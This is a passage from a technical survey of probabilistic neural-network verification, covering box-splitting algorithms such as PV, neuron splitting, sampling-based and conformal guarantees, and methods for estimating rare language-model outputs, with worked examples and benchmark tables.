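A verifier can get tighter bounds by dividing the box, as in ordinary branch and bound. Boetius and colleagues adapted the procedure to probabilities in an algorithm called PV. Applied to flips, it works as follows:

1. Start with one box that contains every possible input. At this point P could be anything from 0 to 1.
2. Take the undecided boxes with the highest probability and compute bounds on the margin in each.
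3. If the margin is positive throughout a box, no input in it flips the label. Subtract the box's probability from the upper limit on P.
4. If the margin is negative throughout, every input in the box flips the label. Add the box's probability to the lower limit on P.
5. Split the boxes that remain undecided and return to step 2.

To prove P ≤ t, the algorithm runs until its upper limit on the flip probability P falls to t. If the lower limit rises above t first, the claim is false. One flipped input has no effect on P, so the verifier must find whole boxes of flipped inputs to refute the claim.

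The worked network from earlier shows how this goes, now with a smaller constant so that some inputs do flip the label:

y = 1.5 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2)

The original input is (0, 0), where y is 1.5. Each coordinate of the perturbed input is uniform between −1 and 1. The label flips where y is negative, which happens on the right-hand side of the square, and the exact P is 9/64, or about 0.141.

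Linear bounds like those in PROVEN, computed over the undivided square, give −0.5 − x1 ≤ y ≤ 1.5 − 2x1. The lower bound is positive when x1 is below −0.5, and the upper bound is negative when x1 is above 0.75, so P lies between 0.125 and 0.75.

We now divide the square into 16 boxes of side 0.5, each with probability 1/16, and use only interval bounds. In the 12 boxes where x1 is at most 0.5, the two ReLUs add up to at most 1.5, so y is never negative. The four boxes on the right remain undecided because their lower bound is −1 and their upper bounds are positive. This proves P ≤ 0.25.

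Splitting each of these four boxes into four gives 16 boxes of side 0.25, each with probability 1/64. Interval bounds prove only that the two right-hand corner boxes always flip, which raises the lower limit to 2/64 and leaves the upper limit at 0.25. Linear bounds prove that the eight boxes with x1 above 0.75 always flip and that four of the other eight never do. That leaves four boxes undecided, so P lies between 8/64 and 12/64, or 0.125 and 0.188.

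The algorithm needs the exact probability of every box. When the inputs are independent, this is simply the product of the probabilities of the separate ranges. For correlated Gaussian noise, Boetius and colleagues write the noise as a linear function of independent noise and put this function in front of the network as an extra layer. They can also handle mixtures of distributions and categorical, integer and unbounded inputs. For an unbounded input, they split first at zero and then farther out, doubling the distance each time, until the remaining tail has too little probability to matter.

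Boetius and colleagues prove that the algorithm is sound and that, with suitable splitting rules, it eventually settles every question except borderline ones, such as whether P ≤ t when P is exactly t. One can stop the algorithm at any time and still have valid limits on P. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, and they leave rounding errors in the probabilities to future work.

### Why more inputs defeat it

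With d inputs, the grid of 16 boxes above grows to 4^d boxes, or about a million for ten inputs. PV avoids much of this grid by not splitting large boxes it has already decided. But it cannot decide a box that the decision boundary passes through. The boundary has one dimension fewer than the input space, so it may touch about 4^(d−1) boxes of the grid, such as the four on the right in the example.

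This also determines how fast the limits approach each other. With d inputs, halving the side of the boxes roughly halves the undecided probability but takes about 2^(d−1) times as many boxes along the boundary. That factor is 16 for five inputs and about 500 million for 30. The estimate assumes that the boundary depends on all the inputs and that the boxes shrink equally in every direction.

Results for the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, which have five inputs, roughly fit this estimate. The table shows the share of inputs that violate a safety property when all inputs in the property's region are equally likely. PV computed the limits, and ProVe_SLR, an earlier program by Marzari and colleagues, computed the exact values.

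| Network | PV, 10 seconds | PV, 1 hour | Exact | Time for exact value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,3 | 0.17–2.92% | 1.12–1.75% | 1.43% | 8 h 46 min |
| 4,9 | 0.00–3.31% | 0.08–0.29% | 0.15% | 12 h 21 min |
| 5,8 | 0.90–4.13% | 1.97–2.57% | 2.20% | 4 h 35 min |

If each halving of the gap between the limits takes 16 times the work, then running for an hour instead of ten seconds, which is 360 times as long, should shrink the gap by a factor of about four. In the three networks, it shrank by factors of four, sixteen and five. A rough limit is sufficient for many purposes, and ten seconds of computation is enough to prove that fewer than 5% of inputs violate the property in each network.

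### Comparisons with earlier programs

FairSquare (Albarghouthi et al., 2017) also divides the input space into boxes and adds up their probabilities. It tests fairness, for instance whether a network that decides on job applications accepts disadvantaged people at least 80% as often as others. This criterion is a ratio of probabilities, so FairSquare has to bound several probabilities at once. It finds its boxes with a general logic solver, which is slow. Its test problems have two or three inputs and networks with one or two hidden neurons. In the comparison by Boetius and colleagues, PV solved four more of these problems than FairSquare within 15 minutes. Where both succeeded, the median time was 4 seconds for PV and 44 seconds for FairSquare.

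SpaceScanner, by Converse and colleagues (2020), divides the input space into regions with flat sides that need not be boxes. Converse and colleagues tested it on the robustness of one ACAS Xu network and reported a mean of 33 minutes per problem. PV took a mean of 21 seconds and a maximum of 209 seconds on similar problems, using a slower desktop computer without a graphics processor. The comparison is not exact because Boetius and colleagues had no access to SpaceScanner's code and had to draw their own reference inputs at random. These problems are much easier than those in the table above because only two of the network's five inputs varied, by at most 5% of their range.

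To find PV's limits, Boetius and colleagues built MiniACSIncome, a harder set of problems based on US census data. A network predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year from between one and eight variables, such as age, education and weekly working hours. PV has to prove or disprove that the predictions treat men and women similarly. It took less than 30 minutes with up to seven variables. With eight, it exceeded the one-hour time limit, although the network had only ten hidden neurons.

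All the variables are discrete, so a computer could in principle test every combination. There are 38,000 combinations for four variables and 2.4 billion for eight. Testing them all was faster than PV for up to three variables and slower for four or more.

Network size affected PV's running time much less than the number of inputs did. With four input variables, PV took about as long on a network with a layer of 10,000 neurons as on much smaller networks. Boetius and colleagues caution that the larger networks predicted no better on this task, so their decision boundaries may not have been more complicated.

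### Counting is harder than searching

Computing P is also hard in theory. Ordinary verification determines whether any counterexample exists, which is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Computing P also requires counting the counterexamples. According to Boetius and colleagues, Marzari and colleagues proved in 2023 that counting a network's unsafe inputs is #P-complete. The class #P (read "sharp P") contains the problems of counting the solutions to NP problems, and a #P-complete problem is at least as hard as any other in the class.

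The logic puzzles from the verification competition show the connection. Take a formula with v variables and the network that represents it, and set each input to 0 or 1 by tossing a fair coin. Suppose the label flips exactly when all the clauses are true. Then

P = number of solutions / 2^v

Computing P exactly is enough to count the solutions. Counting them is at least as hard as deciding whether any exist, and it can be much harder. For example, when every clause has only two variables, fast algorithms can decide whether a solution exists, but counting the solutions is still #P-complete.

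Proving that P ≤ t doesn't require computing P exactly, but in general this doesn't make the problem easy. The number of solutions is between 0 and 2^v, so a program that could decide whether P ≤ t for any t could be used to find the exact number by binary search, in about v + 1 runs. A program that did this fast for every network and threshold would therefore also give a fast way to count solutions.

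Like NP-completeness, this is a worst-case result, so particular networks may still have quick proofs, especially when P is far below t and loose bounds suffice. It also does not affect sampling, which estimates P to within a fixed margin without an exact count.

### Choosing better splits

Later methods try to use fewer boxes. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, place the cuts with the help of samples. For each undecided box, their program does the following:

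1. Run the network on random inputs from the box and keep mostly those whose output is close to the boundary between safe and unsafe.
2. Fit a regression tree to these samples. Each branching of the tree compares one input with a threshold, so the tree divides the box into smaller boxes, with cuts that tend to follow the boundary.
3. Use CROWN to test whether each new box is entirely safe or entirely unsafe.

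The samples affect only where the cuts go. CROWN proves the result for each box, so the bounds on the probability hold with certainty, as in PV.

On nine ACAS Xu networks with Gaussian inputs, the gap between the upper and lower bounds was 0.015 to 0.076 after 47 to 386 seconds on a GPU. Plain branch and bound reached its two-hour time limit on all nine. The version tested always split the longest side of a box, which Boetius and colleagues had found less effective in practice than estimating how much each split will improve the bounds. The comparison may therefore understate what PV can do.

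The largest problem in the paper is a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs. The program stopped splitting boxes whose probability was below 0.001, and it left gaps of 0.08, 0.23, 0.27 and 0.65 for two networks and two safety properties. A gap of 0.65 gives hardly any information about safety. ProbStar, an earlier program that works only for ReLU networks, left gaps of 0.36 to 0.83 on the same problems. Li, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method still suffers from the curse of dimensionality in the worst case. Scher and Trügler's fog classifier has ten inputs, one more than the rocket controller, although weather noise would cover a smaller part of its input space.

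### Splitting on neurons

Verifiers for images avoid the grid by splitting on unstable ReLUs instead of inputs. Boetius and colleagues considered this approach promising for probabilities but difficult, because the resulting regions are no longer boxes and their probabilities are harder to compute. Wang and Tsiotras (2025) implemented it in *BaB-prob*.

On the worked network, splitting on both ReLUs gives four branches, and y is linear in each:

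- When both are on, y is 1.5 − 2x1. This branch contributes 7/64 to P.
- When only the first is on, y is 1.5 − x1 − x2. This branch contributes 1/64.
- When only the second is on, y is 1.5 − x1 + x2. This branch also contributes 1/64.
- When both are off, y is 1.5 and the label never flips.

The sum is 9/64, the exact value, whereas 28 boxes left a gap of 0.06. The number of branches depends on the unstable ReLUs, so a network with 3,000 inputs and the same two ReLUs would have the same number of branches. In a deep network, the verifier stops long before splitting every ReLU. It computes linear bounds for each branch and uses them to bound the branch's probability from above and below.

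The input to a ReLU in the first layer is a linear function of the network's input, so a flat surface separates the inputs that switch the ReLU on from those that switch it off. For a later ReLU, the verifier may have only linear bounds, and for some inputs these don't determine which branch the input belongs to. Wang and Tsiotras call the probability of such inputs the uncertainty level of the ReLU. One version of their program works through the network layer by layer, which keeps this level at zero. The other accepts a small level if the split is expected to give a better bound on the output, and this worked better for convolutional networks, which have many more neurons.

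The experiments tested whether the label has at least a 95% probability of staying the same under weak Gaussian noise. The table shows the percentage of cases each method settled within the limit of 120 seconds per case. For BaB-prob, it shows the better of the two versions.

| Networks | Inputs | PROVEN | PV | BaB-prob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 10 | 92 | 48 |
| Sentence classifiers | 30 | 35 | 42 | 99.8 |
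| CIFAR-10, ten hidden layers of 1,024 | 3,072 | 50 | 43 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10, four convolutional layers | 3,072 | 3 | 0 | 33 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 49 | 7 | 57 |

Splitting inputs works better for the five inputs of ACAS Xu, and splitting neurons works better for 30 or more inputs. PV's results for CIFAR-10 do not show that it can divide a 3,072-dimensional space, because its average times imply that it settled each case within a fraction of a second or not at all. Most likely the first bounds already covered nearly all of the noise, as in the simple bound from a certified region, and further splits achieved nothing.

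Wang and Tsiotras prove that their algorithm is sound and complete for ReLU networks, but the proof assumes exact probabilities for the branches. After k splits, a branch's probability is the chance that k + 1 linear functions of the noise all have the required sign. This has a simple formula for one function but is slow to calculate for many, so the program estimates it by sampling. Its answers hold with a confidence above 99.99% in nearly all cases, but they are not deterministic certificates.

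Once sampling is allowed, the network could also be sampled directly. As in the comparison with PRoA, 180 noisy pictures without a flip show with the same confidence that P is at most 5%. At this threshold, the experiments therefore show that splitting on neurons beats other verifiers, but not that it beats plain sampling. Splitting on neurons could become a deterministic method for high-dimensional noise if the branch probabilities came from numerical integration with guaranteed error bounds.

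*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) introduces *PT-LiRPA*, a framework that uses samples to narrow the ranges of the hidden neurons before it computes linear bounds. Its guarantee therefore depends on a confidence level from this earlier stage onward.

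## Can proof and sampling be combined?

Researchers have combined proof and sampling in several ways, but for a single picture and a known noise distribution, plain sampling usually supports the same claim about the flip probability P with fewer runs of the network. A combination achieves more when proof and sampling serve different purposes, for instance when sampling picks the pictures and a verifier proves that small changes to each one don't change the network's classification.

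### Sampled ranges for hidden neurons

*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* introduces PT-LiRPA, which changes how a verifier such as CROWN bounds the input to each ReLU. Proven bounds are usually much too wide in deep layers. PT-LiRPA instead runs the network on random inputs from the perturbation set, typically 350,000, and records the smallest and largest value at each neuron. The rest of the calculation stays the same, including the last step, which takes the worst input in the perturbation set.

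The paper illustrates this with a network of two inputs and two hidden layers whose true minimum output is −33. CROWN's lower bound is −42. Using ranges from 10,000 random inputs raises the bound to −34.4.

Sampled ranges are slightly too narrow, because some inputs always lie beyond the most extreme ones drawn. Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, who developed PT-LiRPA, therefore offer two guarantees. The weaker one uses Samuel Wilks's 1942 result to show that, with a chosen confidence, the final linear bound holds on at least a fraction R of the perturbation set, such as 99.9% of its volume. Adversarial examples may exist in the remainder, so this guarantee limits P for uniform noise but does not certify the worst case.

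The stronger guarantee requires a safety margin at both ends of each range. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima and minima, gives the size of the margin from the spacing between the most extreme draws. If every widened range contains all the values its neuron can take, the linear bound holds for every input in the set. The confidence level applies to the draws that set the ranges, so at 99%, no more than one run in a hundred should produce a range that is too narrow.

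The table shows the average L∞ radius that each method certified on ten pictures per ReLU network. The radii in the smoothing column apply to the majority vote, not to the network itself.

| Pictures | Layers × hidden units | CROWN | PROVEN | Smoothing | PT-LiRPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 2 × 1,024 | 0.0357 | 0.0556 | 0.0461 | 0.0558 |
| Digits | 3 × 1,024 | 0.0311 | 0.0352 | 0.0345 | 0.0665 |
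| CIFAR-10 | 5 × 2,048 | 0.0024 | 0.0026 | 0.0078 | 0.0087 |
| CIFAR-10 | 7 × 1,024 | 0.0020 | 0.0021 | 0.0063 | 0.0047 |

The radius was 1.6 to 3.6 times CROWN's. On three digit-classification networks, it was 1.4 to 1.9 times that of newer verifiers such as α-CROWN and β-CROWN. Sampling added less than a second to the total computing time.

The 99% confidence claimed for these radii is hard to justify. If each end of a range is too narrow with probability p, a network with m hidden neurons gets a confidence of 1 − 2mp. For 1,024 neurons, 99% confidence requires p to be below 0.000005. But when Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli varied p on the two-layer digit network, PT-LiRPA's bounds became looser than α-CROWN's once p fell below about 0.005. At p = 0.005, 2mp is about 10, so the formula guarantees nothing. On this network, then, no value of p both makes the bounds tighter than α-CROWN's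 and justifies the claimed confidence.

The safety margin must also cover a larger shortfall when there are many inputs. Suppose a neuron adds up 784 inputs with weights of w or −w, and each input varies uniformly by up to r. The sum can change by as much as 784wr, but the largest change in 350,000 draws is typically about 73wr, less than a tenth of that. The theory behind the margin is exact only in the limit of infinitely many draws, and 350,000 draws may be far from that limit in 784 dimensions.

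Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli also added PT-LiRPA to α,β-CROWN and ran the combination on older competition benchmarks. It reported 21 of 24 TinyImageNet properties as robust, up from 15 with α,β-CROWN alone, and the total time fell from 1,430 to 426 seconds. On 72 CIFAR-10 properties about uneven lighting, the number reported as robust rose from 69 to 71. α,β-CROWN alone had left all eight additional properties undecided, so there is no proof to check these answers against.

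### Regions that are almost entirely safe

*Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023) introduces ε-ProVe, a program that maps where a network is safe. It divides the input space into boxes, as PV does, but tests each box with random inputs instead of proven bounds. It lists a box as safe if all the sampled inputs are safe, or as unsafe if all are unsafe. It splits mixed boxes further, down to a minimum size set by ε.

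Nothing about the network itself is proven, and a box listed as safe may contain adversarial examples. The theorem limits their share. With probability α, at most a fraction 1 − R of the points listed as safe are violations. The confidence α again refers to the luck of the draws, and it covers all the boxes together. For m boxes, each needs

n ≥ ln(1 − α^(1/m)) / ln R

draws. With α = 99%, R = 99.9% and 10,000 boxes, this is about 13,800 draws per box. The theorem also guarantees that the safe area found is close to the true one, provided the safe inputs are not scattered over many tiny pieces.

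Such a map is useful for a controller with a few inputs, because an engineer can see which speeds or distances cause problems. A verifier could then try to prove ε-ProVe's boxes. The map is impractical for images, as PV's boxes are, because the decision boundary passes through far too many boxes.

### Output sets from conformal prediction

As mentioned earlier, the verifier NNV can use conformal prediction for large networks. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) describes the basic construction, which Hashemi and colleagues developed:

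1. Draw m random inputs from the noise distribution and run the network on each.
2. Reduce each run to a single score, such as the largest deviation of any output from its typical value. Each deviation is divided by a scale for that output, and a separate set of draws supplies the typical values and scales.
3. Sort the scores and take the ℓ-th smallest as the limit.
4. Return the box of all outputs whose score is within the limit.

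The box contains the output for a new random input with high probability. With m = 8,000 and ℓ = 7,999, for example, it contains the outputs for at least 99.9% of future inputs from the same noise distribution, with 99.7% confidence. The confidence is the probability that 8,000 random draws produce a box this reliable. Neither figure depends on the network's size or its number of inputs or outputs.

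If ℓ = m, the probability that the box misses more than a share q of the outputs is at most (1 − q)^m, the same formula as for m draws without a flip. *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2023) shows a similar equivalence in general by reducing this kind of conformal prediction to scenario optimisation, a method that chooses a limit satisfied by all but a few samples.

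For a question about labels, the box can even be worse than counting flips. Suppose the score for "cat" varies between 3 and 10 and the score for "dog" between 1 and 5, but they rise and fall together, so "cat" always leads by at least 2. No draw flips the label, yet the box includes the point where "cat" scores 3 and "dog" scores 5, so "dog" would win. Interval bound propagation loses precision in the same way. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) avoids this loss by using the distance between the output and the set of acceptable outputs as the nonconformity score. For a classifier, the margin can serve as this score, and the method then amounts to counting flips.

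A conformal set, like any result from random draws, also gives no guarantee about the worst case. The properties in the verification competition concern the worst case.

Output sets are more useful as one part of a larger proof. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) considers a network that estimates a vehicle's position from sensor data. Samples give a limit on the estimation error that holds with high probability. A verifier then uses the known equations of motion to compute every state the vehicle can reach while the error stays within that limit. The proof covers only the control system because nobody can describe the perception network's inputs with equations.

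### Probably approximately global certification

Each certificate so far covers only the area around one input. Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, ask how often pictures from a whole data distribution are robust. No useful classifier can be robust at every input, because it must have a decision boundary, and a small change to an input near that boundary can change its label. Blohm and colleagues therefore consider only predictions with a confidence of at least κ, where confidence is the network's score, between 0 and 1, for its chosen label.

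Their procedure draws random pictures and computes the confidence and the radius for each, where the radius is the distance to the nearest adversarial example. A verifier can give a proven lower bound on the radius, and an attack can give an estimate. Each picture is then a point in a plane, with confidence on the horizontal axis and radius on the vertical axis. A picture counts against the claim "confidence of at least κ implies a radius of at least ρ" if its confidence is at least κ and its radius is below ρ. The points that count against a claim therefore lie in a quarter of the plane, bounded by a horizontal and a vertical line.

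A result from learning theory states that a large enough random sample will, with high probability, contain a point from every such quarter-plane that has a probability of at least ε. If the sample contains no point in a particular quarter-plane, its probability is therefore below ε. To turn this into a statement about confident predictions, Blohm and colleagues divide by p_min, a lower limit on the share of pictures with a confidence of at least κ:

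probability that the radius is below ρ, given a confidence of at least κ < ε / p_min

The required sample size depends on ε, the permitted chance of error and the simple shape of the quarter-planes, but not on the number of pixels, because the argument uses only two numbers per picture. With ε = 0.0001, p_min = 0.01 and a 1% chance of error, the procedure needs 989,534 pictures, and the formula limits the share of exceptions to 1%. For a single pair of ρ and κ chosen in advance, the simple rule for draws without a failure would need about 46,000 pictures to reach the same ε. The larger sample covers all pairs at once, so users can choose the pair after looking at the results.

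The guarantee is "global" in the sense that it covers a share of the data distribution. Up to 1% of the confident pictures may have a smaller radius, and the guarantee does not identify which ones. The 99% confidence is over the random draw of the sample.

The tool that measures the radii determines whether they are proven. For digits, Blohm and colleagues used auto_LiRPA, the software library behind α,β-CROWN, to prove radii for up to 31,635 pictures. This took about four hours for a network with 1.7 million parameters. For CIFAR-10 they used PGD, an attack that can miss a closer adversarial example, so those results show how far away PGD finds adversarial examples but don't prove a radius for any picture. The PGD runs took up to five hours for their largest network, which has 9.5 million parameters.

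The guarantees held on separate test pictures in 211 of 230 runs. Blohm and colleagues suspect that most of the exceptions came from their sampling, because they had to add Gaussian noise to a smaller set of pictures to get enough samples. In their theory, if the probabilities under the sampled and the true distribution differ by up to Λ, the limit becomes (ε + Λ)/(p_min − Λ). With the CIFAR-10 settings, a Λ of 0.001 raises the limit from 1% to 12%, and a Λ of 0.005 raises it above 100%, which makes it meaningless.

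### Would plain sampling support the same claim?

Suppose a user tests a classifier with 1,024 hidden neurons on one photograph, with uniform noise within a perturbation set, and wants to claim with 99% confidence that P is at most 0.1%. The table compares how many draws each method needs, according to its own formula.

| Method | Draws | What else the user learns |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 4,603 without a flip | nothing |
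| PT-LiRPA, weaker guarantee | 11.8 million per neuron | a linear bound on the margin that holds almost everywhere in the set |
| ε-ProVe, 10,000 boxes | 13,800 per box | which parts of the set are almost entirely safe |
| Conformal output set | 4,603, plus some to set the scales | how far each output can move |
| Probably approximately global certification | no claim about one photograph | how confidence and radius are related across pictures |

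Plain sampling supports this claim with the least computation, and it works for any noise that a program can generate. PT-LiRPA and ε-ProVe sample uniformly from a box, so the shares they report are shares of the box's volume. A claim about Gaussian noise or a tilting camera would require changing how they sample.

PT-LiRPA's stronger guarantee is meant to establish that the set contains no adversarial examples at all, which plain sampling cannot do. If its confidence level were sound, the extra work would be worthwhile. A user who doubts the margins can still use the samples. If none of the 350,000 samples flips the label, P is at most 0.0013% with 99% confidence, and no linear bound is needed.

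Global certification with a verifier also goes beyond sampling noise alone. The verifier checks the whole neighbourhood of each sampled picture, which no number of random changes can prove safe. Sampling is still needed because no verifier can examine every picture a camera might take. But verifiers can prove safety only within small radii, so we learn little about P for dense noise from the guarantee.

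### Rare outputs of language models

Verifiers cannot handle large language models, and plain sampling becomes too slow for an output that occurs once in a billion inputs. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried to estimate such probabilities with only 65,536 runs of the model. They used small transformers with one, two and four layers and eight artificial input distributions, such as random English words or fragments of code. For each distribution, they estimated how often the model ranks a particular token (a word or part of a word) as the most likely next one. The true probabilities lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Wu and Hilton measured them by plain sampling with 4.3 billion inputs, which yields only about four hits for the rarest tokens, so those reference values are uncertain by about half.

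One of their two approaches, importance sampling, draws inputs from a different distribution, under which the rare target output is more common, and corrects for this with weights. An input that is a thousand times as likely under the new distribution counts a thousandth as much. One version adjusts each position in the text separately, according to how much each token raises the target's score on average. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time, so it can find combinations of tokens that matter only together. Both fail if they find no input that produces the target.

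The other approach uses the model's internals and does not need to find such an input. Quadratic logit decomposition (QLD) records the activations, the list of numbers that the model computes just before its final scores. It splits each list into two parts, one along a direction that favours the target token and one containing the rest. Combining every first part with every second part turns 65,536 recorded lists into 4.3 billion artificial ones. QLD then computes the share of these that would produce the target, using sorting to avoid building each combination. The estimate is correct only if the two parts are statistically independent, but QLD makes them uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition.

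Importance sampling was more accurate than the methods based on the model's internals, and both were better than plain sampling with the same number of runs. Wu and Hilton are still interested in the methods based on internals because training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate is much the same as adversarial training, which works only on failures that someone can find.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) objects to how this comparison was scored. The error measure was undefined for an estimate of zero, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a user would not know. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often returns zero for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu propose an error measure that stays finite when the estimate is zero and lets users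 choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates.

They also apply multi-level splitting to activations. Their method fits a probability distribution to recorded activations, then moves a population of artificial activations in stages towards those that produce the target token. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, the method beat the strongest earlier method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, QLD could do better because it tends to overestimate.

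Neither method that uses the model's internals gives a confidence level for the true probability. Splitting would give an unbiased estimate under ideal conditions, but only for the fitted distribution. The recorded activations also contain little information about the rare region that the estimate depends on. Someone who needs a guarantee for these small models would still have to run the 4.3 billion samples.
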